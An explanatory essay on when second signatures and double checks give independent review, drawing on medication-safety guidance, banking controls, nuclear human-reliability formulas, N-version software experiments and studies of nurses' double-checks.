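# Second signatures and peer sign-offs: when they give independent review and when they do not

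## What a second signature is meant to do

Under a second-signature rule, a decision takes effect only when a second person or body has also approved it. Hospitals apply such rules to dangerous drugs, banks to payments, airlines to work on flight controls, and governments to some engineering designs and some serious medical decisions. The first signer proposes or certifies the decision, and the second signer decides whether to confirm it.

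A doctor prescribes a dose of chemotherapy. In the hospital pharmacy, a pharmacist recalculates the dose, draws the drug into a syringe, compares the syringe with the order and signs. On the ward, a nurse recalculates the dose from the doctor's order, compares the answer with the syringe and signs too. The patient receives the drug only after this second signature. If the nurse's figure differs from the pharmacist's, nobody gives the dose until someone has found out why. These steps, except for the signatures, come from *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that works to prevent medication errors.

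Now suppose the nurse is busy, reads the pharmacist's figure off the label, finds it plausible and signs. The chart carries the same two names as before, so nobody who reads it afterwards can tell which of the two happened.

In the first version, the nurse made an independent check, which is a check made from the original evidence, without seeing the first signer's answer and without a stake in agreeing with it. In the other version, the nurse made a primed check, because the pharmacist's answer came first. Even a remark can prime a check. If a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial, says that this is five units of insulin and asks a colleague to check it, ISMP considers the check ineffective because the nurse has already told the colleague what to find. The Western Australian health department (WA Health) poster *Independent double checks* suggests leaving out the figure and asking the colleague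 to check that the medication and the dose or rate are correct for the patient. The poster defines the check as one that two people make "alone and apart from each other" before they compare results.

### Honest error, fraud and shared responsibility

Organizations require a second signature to catch honest mistakes, to deter fraud, or to share responsibility for a decision that nobody should carry alone. A single rule often has to serve all three purposes, but they call for different kinds of independence, and an arrangement that suits one may do little for another.

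The fullest official account of the case of honest error is the Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), written for contractors who run American nuclear and other energy facilities. Its reasoning is that any operator, however proficient, can make a mistake, but two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently (how unlikely depends on how independent they are). The guide defines verification as checking that an operation, a calculation or the position of a component conforms to established criteria, without altering anything. Independence means that the verifier has not been influenced by watching or taking part in the original work.

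The guide's example shows why this definition is demanding. An operator reads a step from a procedure, checks the label on a valve, turns the valve and ticks the step off while a colleague looks on. The colleague will naturally assume that the operator did it correctly, but the operator may have misread the procedure or the label, or turned the wrong valve. A verifier who arrives later, walks through the procedure alone and reads the label afresh will probably find the mistake. The guide therefore recommends separating the verifier from the operator by time and distance. The two can still work for the same employer, on the same shift and for the same pay, because this separation has nothing to do with money or loyalty.

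Even here, using a different person has limits. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise inside one person's head, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as confusing two drugs in near-identical packaging. Another person will rarely repeat the slip but may well misread the same package, so the second signer also needs different evidence to catch that kind of mistake. The Department of Energy allows something similar for another reason. Where visiting the component would expose the verifier to significant radiation, it recommends an alternative such as a reliable remote indicator or process readings, and those readings do not depend on whether anyone read the label correctly.

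Fraud is a different problem, because the first signer already knows that something is wrong and is trying to hide it. International standards for bank supervisors, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), list double signatures under the "four-eyes principle", along with cross-checking, dual control of assets and the segregation of duties. The standards also call for banks to separate the functions of committing the bank, paying out its funds and accounting for its assets and liabilities. An employee who could do all three alone could invent a debt, pay it and falsify the accounts to hide the theft. When different people perform these functions, the same theft requires an accomplice, a stolen password or an inattentive colleague.

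When a second signature is meant to catch fraud, independence of interest matters more than time and distance. The second signer must have no share in the proceeds and no reason to protect the first. The second signer also needs evidence that the first does not control, because a dishonest first signer prepares the papers to look right. The sums in a forged invoice will agree even if the second signer recalculates every figure, but a call to the supplier on a number from the bank's own records would expose the forgery.

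The remaining purpose, sharing responsibility, gets less attention in official documents and possibly more on the job. According to ISMP, many practitioners see it as the main point of a double check, and their enthusiasm for checking is linked to worry about their own errors. This is a legitimate purpose. A society may want two doctors to answer for a grave decision so that it does not rest on one person's values, and a bank may want two officers to answer for a large loan. To share responsibility, the second signer can know the first signer's view and discuss the case at length, but must have enough knowledge to form a view, enough authority to refuse, and a real prospect of having to answer for the result.

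The aim of sharing responsibility can conflict with the aim of catching mistakes. Two people who check a drug together feel that they have shared the burden, but they give up the independence that helps them spot errors. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners considered independence an essential feature of a double check, while three-quarters preferred to check together. Worse, each checker may relax because the other is there. *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes*, NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's guidance for the British health service, lists a false sense of security among the risks of a second check, with staff presuming that someone else will catch the mistake.

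### The main forms

The simplest form is joint checking, in which two people look at the same thing at the same time. Industry calls the looser version peer checking: a worker asks a colleague to watch or confirm a step. Under the definition in the Department of Energy's 1993 guide, this is not independent verification, because the colleague has observed the work. The guide also allows a stricter joint check, called concurrent dual verification, for jobs where a separate check is impossible or would come too late. To verify the setting of a throttle valve, for example, the verifier may have to watch someone set it. A wrongly placed jumper (a temporary electrical connection) could shut down critical equipment at once, so checking it afterwards would be of little use. The operator and the verifier each identify the component on their own and agree on the action, and the verifier then watches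 the operator carry it out. There is some independence in identifying the component, but none in the action. The department has since archived the guide, and its catalogue lists the more general *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) as current, but the 1993 definitions remain unusually clear.

Health services use a definition close to the Department of Energy's. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service defines an independent second check as two people each verifying the information, without knowing the other's result, before the process moves on. It distinguishes this from the self-check, which all staff must do anyway. It adds that a lone worker can approximate a second check by checking their own work twice with a gap in between. This may help with slips, but it does nothing about fraud, does not share responsibility, and is not a second signature in the sense used here.

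Checks made after a decision has taken effect can uncover a wrong payment but cannot stop it. They do have an advantage against fraud that continues over a long period. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) recommends that banks keep employees in sensitive posts away from work long enough for all pending transactions to clear, and that someone else process their daily work meanwhile. A fraud that needs daily attention from the person running it is then likely to surface. This check doesn't depend on anyone suspecting the employee, who is not there to explain away an odd entry.

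Banks' usual form of prior approval is maker and checker. In *Why Dual Approval Matters*, Kayhan (2024) explains to Citigroup's customers that the maker creates the payment request and the checker reviews and approves it. The checker ordinarily sees the maker's finished request, so the arrangement primes the checker by design. Its strength is that neither person can make a payment alone. Yet Kayhan, who works in fraud risk, begins the case for the control with honest mistakes. Customers who adopt dual approval to catch such mistakes may be getting less than they think, unless the checker goes back to the invoice.

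In medicine, a second opinion is the judgement of another doctor who examines the patient, the records or both. Usually the patient asks for it and is free to ignore it. It becomes a second signature when the law requires two doctors' opinions before anyone may act. A second opinion is also broader than a nurse's check of whether the dose in a syringe matches the order. The second doctor judges whether the treatment is right, and two competent doctors can disagree about that without either having made a mistake.

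Aircraft maintenance uses duplicate inspections. After work on a system whose failure could endanger the aircraft, such as the flight controls, a qualified person who did not do the work inspects it again before the aircraft returns to service. This is close to independent verification, but reassembly can hide the part that needs checking. The inspection then has to happen before the part is covered, when the mechanic who did the work is very likely standing next to it.

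Finally, in peer review, one organisation examines another of the same kind, often a competitor. The Department of Energy (2014), for example, describes a voluntary peer review programme it set up for its purchasing in July 1999. Federal and contractor procurement managers could use the programme to assess whether their control systems worked and complied with the rules. It was intended partly to "inject more independence and objectivity" into the review process. Such a review produces findings, and it amounts to a second signature only if a decision, such as whether to grant a licence, has to wait for a favourable result.

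Peers are appealing as reviewers because they understand the work, but it is harder to say whether they are independent. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, argue for independent review on the supposition that those who use or benefit from a project may not be its most objective reviewers. They cite a 1996 Defense Department rule that called for assessments from people independent of both the developer and the user. A peer organisation meets this test. But it belongs to the same trade, may share the same assumptions, and may expect the organisation it reviews this year to review it next year. That expectation can lead to reciprocal countersigning, an understanding, spoken or not, that two parties sign for each other.

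### Four questions about independence

Whether a second signer is independent depends on what they see, who chooses them, who pays them, and what happens to them if they refuse to sign. Banking supervisors have considered all four for internal auditors, the staff who test a bank's own controls. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) distinguishes independence, which is freedom from conditions that threaten unbiased work, from objectivity, which is an unbiased attitude of mind. The four factors are conditions, so an outsider can inspect them, which is rarely possible with an attitude.

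A second signer may see all of the evidence, some of it or none. The Basel Committee wants auditors to have full and unconditional access to a bank's records, files and data. A nurse who checks a dose against the doctor's order has the evidence that matters, while one who reads only the label has just the first signer's conclusion. In pre-signing, someone signs a form before the case it concerns is known, so even a genuine signature from an honest, well-qualified person can add no judgement.

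The first signer often chooses the second informally, turning to whoever is nearest or quickest, so the choice is easy to overlook. A first signer who can choose among several colleagues will learn, even without bad faith, which of them asks the fewest questions. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wants auditors to be able to act on their own initiative in every area of the bank. It also recommends rotating them because routine can dull critical judgement, and it bars recruits from inside the bank from auditing their former responsibilities until a long enough "cooling-off" period has passed.

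The Committee lets a bank pay its own auditors but asks that their pay be set independently of the business lines they audit. By this standard, being paid by the organisation under review does not disqualify a reviewer. The problem arises when the people whose work is under review can raise or cut the reviewer's pay, or give the next contract to someone else.

Refusing to sign nearly always has drawbacks for the second signer. It takes time, and ISMP notes that lack of time recurs in studies of failed checks. It may also mean contradicting a senior person, and ISMP lists deference to authority among the common causes of failure, along with excessive trust in the colleague whose work is under review. Between firms, a refusal may lead to a lost client or a hostile review in return. The BIS standards address this by requiring that control staff have enough expertise and authority to be an effective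 check on the people who bring in business. These pressures can affect the refusal rate, the share of submissions that a second signer rejects or sends back. However, a rate near zero could occur either because the first signers hardly ever err or because the second signers don't check the work.

Which question matters most depends on what the second signature is for. What the second signer sees matters most for catching honest errors. Who chooses and pays the signer matters more for guarding against fraud. If the aim is to share responsibility, a signer who cannot realistically refuse hardly shares it.

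### "I examined this" and "I have no objection"

A second signature can mean that the signer went to the evidence and reached the same conclusion independently. It can also mean only that the signer saw the matter and knew of no reason to stop it. This weaker kind of sign-off has legitimate uses. For example, a head of department who countersigns a purchase may be confirming only that the budget can cover it, and the signature still prevents the first signer from acting alone. But a sign-off of this kind is misleading when later readers take it for an examination. ISMP finds that some staff regard a double check as merely a second signature or biometric scan that lets them complete the task, and it warns against treating the check as a "cosigning" requirement.

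Even a truthful "I examined this" covers only what the signer examined. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's guidance on accuracy checks expressly excludes the clinical check of whether a medicine is safe for the patient. A nurse could therefore correctly confirm that a syringe matches an order that is itself wrong. Several people can also check the same item while nobody checks another. ISMP describes a hospital that might find, on review, that the prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have all calculated or confirmed a cancer patient's body surface area, on which the dose depends, but nobody has verified that the drug belongs to this cycle and day of the treatment.

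The wording of the form can narrow the gap. ISMP recommends checklists that specify exactly which elements of the label and the order to check, and suggests using the same checklist as the record. A form could also include a space for the nurse's recalculated dose. A nurse who had not done the calculation would then have nothing to enter, unless the pharmacist's figure was printed on the same page.

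## How much a second check adds when the checkers are not independent

A second signer contributes only by catching defects that the first signer missed. The number they catch depends partly on the second signer's miss rate (the share of real defects a checker fails to catch) and on dependence (the degree to which one checker's miss makes the other's more likely).

Suppose that a pharmacist and a nurse each miss 10% of wrong doses. (This figure and all the numbers called illustrations below are invented.) Of 1,000 wrong doses, the pharmacist passes 100. If the nurse misses 10% of those, only ten reach patients, and people who ask for a second signature probably expect a tenfold gain like this. But the 100 doses probably include more than their share of errors that are hard to see, because a competent pharmacist has just overlooked all of them. The nurse could miss 55 of them and only 45 of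 the other 900, and still have an overall miss rate of 10%.

### The joint miss rate

To bring dependence into the calculation, score each checker 1 for a defect missed and 0 for a defect caught. The first checker's average score is the miss rate p₁, and its variance is p₁(1 − p₁), as for any quantity that is always 0 or 1. Now multiply the two checkers' scores for each defect. The product is 1 only when both missed it, so the average product is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation r times the two standard deviations. Hence:

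joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When the checkers miss defects independently, r is 0 and the joint miss rate is p₁p₂. If both miss rates are 0.10, the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 at r = 0, 0.055 at r = 0.5 and 0.10 at r = 1. In the illustration, 10, 55 or 100 wrong doses reach patients, and in the last case the nurse's check adds nothing.

If both checkers miss errors at the same rate p, the formula also gives the share of the first checker's misses that the second one catches, which is (1 − r)(1 − p). This share cannot exceed 1 − r, however skilled the checkers are. At r = 0.5, the second checker would miss at least half of what the first one missed, even if both were nearly perfect.

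The correlation between the checkers' misses, r, can also be negative. This happens when each checker tends to catch what the other overlooks, and the pair then misses fewer defects than two independent checkers with the same miss rates would. The correlation cannot reach 1 when the miss rates differ. If one checker misses 10% of defects and the other 5%, the share that both miss cannot exceed 5%, which caps r at about 0.69.

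Two checkers' misses can be positively correlated even if the checkers never talk to each other. Suppose that nine in ten errors are easy to see and each checker misses 2% of them, while one in ten involves two drugs in near-identical packaging and each checker misses 82% of those. Each checker then misses 10% of errors overall. Even if they work in separate rooms on separate days and neither influences the other, both will miss the same 6.8% of errors, so r = 0.64. The separation in time and distance that the Department of Energy recommends does not reduce this kind of dependence.

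### What the nuclear industry assumes

Engineers who estimate the risk of a nuclear accident need a figure for dependence even when nobody has measured it. Their standard source is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Swain and Guttmann mostly consider consecutive tasks that one person performs, but they also discuss a person A who does a job and a person B who checks it. If the two are equally error-prone and fully independent, the chance that A makes an error and B fails to catch it is A's error rate squared. Swain and Guttmann call this situation "most unusual". They also consider complete dependence unlikely here, and expect the level of dependence to fall in between.

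They reduce the range to five levels. In the table, N is the second checker's ordinary miss rate, and the two right-hand columns apply the formulas to the example in which each checker misses 10%.

| Level of dependence | Second checker's miss rate, given a first miss | Equivalent r | Second checker's miss rate at N = 0.10 | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 1/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
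| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 1/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 1/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 10% |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) prints these formulas with the equation numbers of the final 1983 edition. THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the handbook's method. The formulas also reproduce the worked examples in the 1980 draft, where low dependence raises an error rate from 0.003 to 0.05285 and high dependence raises one from 0.005 to 0.5025.

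The handbook's formulas are equivalent to the correlation formula when both checkers have the same miss rate, p. Dividing the joint miss rate by p gives the second checker's miss rate after a first miss, p + r(1 − p) = r + (1 − r)p. Setting r to 1/20 gives the handbook's formula for low dependence, 1/20 + 19p/20, and setting it to 1/7, 1/2 and 1 gives the other three levels. When the miss rates differ, the handbook's weights are no longer correlations.

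Under low dependence, the second checker misses at least 5% of the defects the first one missed. Replacing a second checker who misses 1% of defects with one who misses 0.1% only lowers that share from about 6% to about 5%. An organisation would therefore gain more by changing what the second checker looks at than by hiring a better one.

Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to choose a level of dependence by considering how close the two tasks are in time and space, how closely their functions are related, and how similar the people are in status, training and responsibility. An analyst in doubt between two levels should take the higher. In their best example, a customer brings a tax firm an incorrect but believable record of expenses. The firm cannot check the record, so its work depends completely on the customer's. If the customer also prepares a return separately, the two sets of arithmetic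 are independent. Someone working alone who adds up a column again in the same direction is highly likely to repeat a mistake, but less likely to do so when adding in the opposite direction. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic essentially independent, but the same person will probably still misread an ambiguous instruction the same way.

How independent two checkers are therefore depends on both who they are and the kind of error. Two people can make arithmetic mistakes almost independently and still both be wrong because they copied the same false figure.

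The handbook's numbers have little empirical support. Swain and Guttmann called them interim values and chose them because they gave believable results. They decided against dividing the range into quarters because that made low dependence too different from no dependence, and against a logarithmic scale because it gave joint error rates too low to believe. Yang and Park point out that analysts have nevertheless applied the equations unchanged for over four decades.

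Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from experiments with students operating a nuclear plant simulator. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates of the handbook's dependence weight range from about 20% to 100%, above its levels for low and moderate dependence. But each estimate rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and listing only pairs with at least one joint failure biases the estimates upward. The same student also performed both actions in each pair. The results cast doubt on the handbook's lower values but don't establish the right values for someone checking a colleague's work.

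### Separate authors, shared mistakes

Researchers can test independence more cleanly in software, because they can run several programs on the same inputs and count how often the programs fail together. In N-version programming, a method of making software more reliable, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification. The versions run in parallel, and a voting mechanism accepts the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two out of three will rarely be wrong at once.

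Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and each version went through a million automated tests. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for embedded systems engineers, recounts that many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected a model based on independent failures at the 99% confidence level. In a follow-up, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) describe the programs as extremely reliable individually, but report that more than one version failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict.

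Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the particular problem they had set. Some proponents of N-version programming still attacked the study, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about what they had done. A second version can still catch many of the first version's faults, even if the two fail together more often than chance would suggest. But the experiment undermines the practice of multiplying two small failure rates together and trusting the result.

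The rate at which two checkers miss the same defect gets harder to measure as the checkers get better. Two independent checkers who each miss 1% of defects will both miss one defect in 10,000, so a trial with a few hundred planted errors would reveal little about whether the true rate is one in 10,000 or twenty. Butler and Finelli make a similar point about software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that, at the very low failure rates such software needs, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separate versions fail independently, and that the arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it as given.

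Cost long confined N-version programming mostly to safety-critical systems. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have now made programs cheap enough that people are experimenting with many versions written to one specification. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, gives a detailed example of how agreement between two programs can mislead. His software compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, CelesTrak's and the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT), and counted seven kinds of discrepancy, each by two routes. One program worked directly from the catalogue files, and another, in a different language, queried a database that a script had built from them. The software would have reported failure if any pair of counts had differed. All seven pairs matched, but three of the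 matching counts were wrong.

The largest error was in the count of objects that one catalogue treated as still in orbit and the other as gone. Rovai published a count of 932, and his best figure is now 220. GCAT gives each record a code for the event that ended a phase of the object's flight. The software read some listed codes as "gone" and all others as "in orbit", including the codes for docking and attachment, which accounted for 500 of the 932. For example, GCAT closes the record for the spacecraft Gemini 8 at its docking with its target vehicle, while CelesTrak records its landing. Both records are correct, but the software counted them as a contradiction.

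The two programs differed in language, data structure and method, but both had imported the same list, so they could not have read any object's code differently. For this kind of error r was 1, though it may have been lower for programming mistakes. The other two errors had different causes (one was a catalogue file that the software had never loaded), but comparing the two routes could not reveal them either. Rovai had also been reassured by a third check, whose total exactly matched the sum of six of the seven counts, but it had to match because it counted the same entries in the same database.

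Rovai found the errors by checking the catalogues' documentation and examining the unexplained discrepancies. But the first correction, to 261, was wrong. It treated explosions and collisions as the end of an object, whereas GCAT often continues the object's history as a piece of debris, and 42 of the 261 disagreements were spurious. A later line-by-line reading of GCAT's definitions revealed the mistake.

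He also showed the faulty program to three AI models from one family and asked them to write a second, independent count. Of 75 attempts, 72 still reproduced 932, as did 29 of the 30 in which the request included GCAT's own definitions.

This is one project, described by the person who built it, and Rovai does not say how often such failures occur. But the mechanism is general. A nurse who recalculates a dose from the patient's charted weight will catch a slip in the pharmacist's arithmetic. But if the weight is wrong, both will calculate the same wrong dose, and their agreement will make it look more reliable than a single calculation would.

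### When each checker relies on the other

The analysis so far assumes that each checker's miss rate is the same whether or not someone else also checks. On that assumption, a second check may catch nothing more, but it cannot let more defects through, because a defect gets through only when both checkers miss it. The assumption fails if people check less carefully when they know that a colleague will check too.

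As an illustration, a careful checker working alone might miss 5% of defects. If a second checker is added and both become less careful, each might miss 15%. If their misses were independent, together they would miss 2.25%, and the second signature would still be worth having. If their misses have a correlation of r = 0.5, together they miss 0.0225 + 0.5 × 0.1275, or about 8.6%, which is worse than the single checker. When each misses 15%, the pair does worse than the single checker once r exceeds about 0.22. At r = 0.5, it takes little slackening for the pair to do worse, because this happens once each checker's miss rate passes about 9%.

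Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made the best-known case that redundancy can backfire in this way. After the September 11 attacks, American officials moved quickly to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) argued that more guards might produce less security, for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. For example, each new guard might secretly be working for the attackers. The second is social shirking, the slackening described above, in which guards leave the work to one another. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take greater risks. A bank would be overcompensating if it approved riskier payments because two officers will sign each one, even if both officers checked as carefully as before.

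Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied in the same journal issue with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004). He accepts that guards, unlike spare machine parts, affect one another's performance. He adds that larger forces may also perform worse because managers get the extra cover by making the same guards work longer hours, or hire in a hurry and cut back on background checks and training. An organisation that introduces a second signature without hiring anyone to provide it runs the first of these risks.

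Bunn objects that Sagan's result depends on how fast performance declines. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. If each additional guard instead multiplies individual effectiveness by 0.85, the force's overall effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there well beyond 15 guards. Bunn finds the multiplying version more plausible because many facilities employ large forces, and their managers evidently do not believe that a handful of guards is the limit. This is weak evidence, because those managers could be making the mistake Sagan describes. Bunn's stronger point is that no public data show which curve is right.

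A second signature takes the number of checkers from one to two, and even Sagan's assumptions favour that change if the checkers fail independently. A lone guard fails 25% of the time. If shirking cut each guard's reliability to 60% when a second was added, both would fail only 16% of the time, provided their failures were independent. It takes both shirking and correlation to make the pair worse than the lone guard. With a correlation of 0.5 between their failures, both would fail 28% of the time.

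Bunn also argues that adding guards can make each guard more effective. Some guards at American plants had said that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to lose, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. One traitor could be disastrous in a force of five but probably not in a force of twenty. A larger force also has enough people for a two-man rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. This rule is close to a second signature, and it can deter fraud even where it doesn't reduce honest mistakes.

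Later work has not settled the size of these effects. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as its guard force grew, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism would produce the effect under given assumptions, but not how strong the mechanism is among real guards or signers. Bunn proposes collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already have to stage, but he acknowledges that the guards know when a test is under way and that people are less likely to shirk when they know someone is watching.

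## What the second signer sees: nurses' double-checks and bank payments

Nurses' double-checks are among the few second signatures that researchers have measured directly. An observer can watch two nurses check a dose and then compare what the patient received with what the doctor ordered. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues that hospitals should stop making these checks mandatory. She directs a health research centre at Macquarie University in Australia, and much of the evidence comes from a study her own team carried out in a Sydney children's hospital in 2016.

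### 5,140 doses in a children's hospital

Trained observers shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children, and recorded whether and how a second nurse checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know what checks had been done then compared the observations with the patients' charts to find errors. The hospital required independent double-checks for most drugs. Its policy set out the steps in detail and prohibited nurses from giving each other information about the drug beforehand, so vague instructions cannot explain what happened.

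The rule applied to 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 36 of these (1.0%) independently. For 3,296 (92.5%), they made a primed check, in which one nurse told the other at least one of the details to be confirmed. The remaining 231 (6.5%) had an incomplete check or none. Anyone counting second signatures would have concluded that the nurses followed the policy for more than 90% of these doses.

These mandatory checks made no detectable difference to the error rate. Nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. The researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except for timing, so many of these errors were not wrong drugs or doses. After adjusting for 13 characteristics of the nurses, patients and circumstances, the team estimated that the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check (odds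 ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The true effect could plausibly be anything from a cut of about a third in the odds to a rise of about a fifth.

The interval does not justify Westbrook's current claim that large studies have confirmed that double-checking, as nurses perform it, has no safety benefit. The comparison group contained only 231 doses, and they were not chosen at random. Nurses may have skipped the check when they were rushed or thought a dose was especially safe. The study also cannot show what independent checks achieve, because it included too few to analyse separately.

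For the other 1,577 doses, mostly of drugs the hospital considered less dangerous, nurses could choose whether to ask for a check, and they did so for 416. Among these doses, the odds of an error were 29% lower with a check (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95), and the errors that occurred were potentially less severe. Only seven of the voluntary checks were independent, so independence cannot be the reason they were associated with fewer errors.

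The reason may be that nurses chose when to ask for a check. They were more likely to ask if they had less than two years' experience, if they were not doing something else at the same time, or if the drug was not taken by mouth. A nurse who is doing only one task probably makes fewer mistakes with or without a colleague. The team adjusted for recorded differences like this one, but could not adjust for why a nurse asked. The result overstates the value of the check if nurses asked when they had time to spare, and understates it if they asked when they felt unsure, because those doses were riskier than average. Doubt may also make a check work better, because a nurse who is worried about a calculation gives the colleague something definite to look at.

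The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and the team estimated that mandatory checks took about 133 hours of nursing time a day, or roughly 17 eight-hour shifts. That would cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year, not counting the time nurses spend looking for a colleague.

### How two nurses sign for one check

The Sydney figures show how rare independent checks were. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) describes how nurses on three children's wards in the north of England came to sign without making them. Sutherland, a children's pharmacist, spent 230 hours watching staff. All three wards required independent second checks for most medicines, but he saw very few. One nurse said that, instead, a colleague shows the bottle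 and names the drug and the volume she wants, and the other nurse answers yes or no.

The primed check met the requirement that two registered nurses sign for the medicine, but Sutherland and colleagues call the check "performative at best". The nurses saw little sense in where the rule applied. One pointed out that a single nurse could give an asthma inhaler, but two had to check the same inhaler once it had a yellow spacer (a tube that helps a child inhale the drug) attached. Another saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. The researchers did not count errors, so they cannot say whether these habits harmed anyone.

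Compliance figures can hide such habits. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of whether nurses carry out required checks and how to get them to do so. Reported compliance runs from about half of doses to nearly all, but researchers often count a documented second check as compliance whatever its quality. Alsulami's team divided the process into 15 steps at a British children's hospital. Nurses double-checked 11 of them at least 90% of the time but the dose calculation only 30% of the time, even though a second person is best placed to catch errors such as slips in arithmetic.

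A simulation in Lausanne produced a similar mismatch between what people checked and what was wrong. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) asked 86 pairs of hospital staff to prepare and give morphine to a mannequin in a room with four planted errors. Their department already required an independent double-check for opioids. Between 55% and 63% of pairs noticed each error. Assessors also scored the double-check on seven items, and the median pair completed one.

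Pairs checked the dose most often, in 48% of sessions, although 95% had drawn up the right volume. Only 24% double-checked the patient's identity, and 40% missed that the name and birth date on the wristband did not match the record. The exercise was a training session with no single-checking group, so it cannot show whether a lone nurse would have done better or worse. One of the seven items was speaking clearly and aloud, which primes the colleague.

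*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that were already present when the nurses reached the double-check and could still have been stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses' exchange covered the step that was wrong, but they did not recognise the mistake. A better checklist might bring more of the other 15 errors to the nurses' attention, but it would not be enough to catch the 14 they failed to recognise.

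A simple prompt can help when second checkers fail to look at the evidence they need. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists a 2010 simulation by White's team in which nurses doing the second check used a checklist to look for errors, including a drug meant for another patient. They caught 15% of the wrong-patient errors when the checklist did not mention the patient's identity and 80% when it prompted them to verify it.

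### What trials of double-checking have found

The standard summary of the older evidence is *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama, Westbrook and colleagues. The reviewers found 13 studies, rated only three as good, and concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. None of the studies had measured harm to patients.

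The largest trial they found, by Kruse's team in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards for older patients. Nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The rate was more than a quarter lower with double-checking, but the difference was only about one error per 1,160 doses. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that Kruse's team questioned whether so small an effect mattered clinically. The trial relied on charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors, so the true error rates for both methods were probably higher.

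A 2016 trial by Modic's team shows how easily a study's measurements can favour double-checking. The researchers counted errors from nurses' anonymous self-reports on hospital units that double-checked insulin, but from patients' records on the other units. Nurses are likely to report fewer errors than a reviewer would find, which gave the double-checking units an advantage. Even so, the apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the same nurse giving many doses.

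The best of the early experiments had a different weakness. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses in a simulated treatment room with a wrong drug and a wrong dose. Among the pairs assigned to double-check, all caught the wrong drug and 33% caught the wrong dose. With single-checking, 54% caught the wrong drug and 9% caught the wrong dose. The differences are large, but with so few pairs the estimates are very imprecise, and the two groups handled different drugs. Nurses may be more watchful with insulin, which the double-checking group gave, than with the sedative midazolam. In some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had already become suspicious.

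ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* disputes Koyama's conclusion. It points out that most of the 13 studies did not separate independent from primed checks, and that few tested ISMP's recommendation to reserve double-checks for the most dangerous drugs. Both points are fair. If nurses made mostly primed checks, we can learn little about independent ones from a weak result. ISMP also claims that all seven studies that compared error rates found fewer errors with double-checking. That is hard to reconcile with the review's account of Cochran's study of 12 rural American hospitals, where nine of ten errors reached the patient despite a double-check, against 16 of 23 with a single check and four of 12 with barcode scanning. These numbers are far too small to show that double-checking makes things worse, but they do not support the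 claim that every study favoured it.

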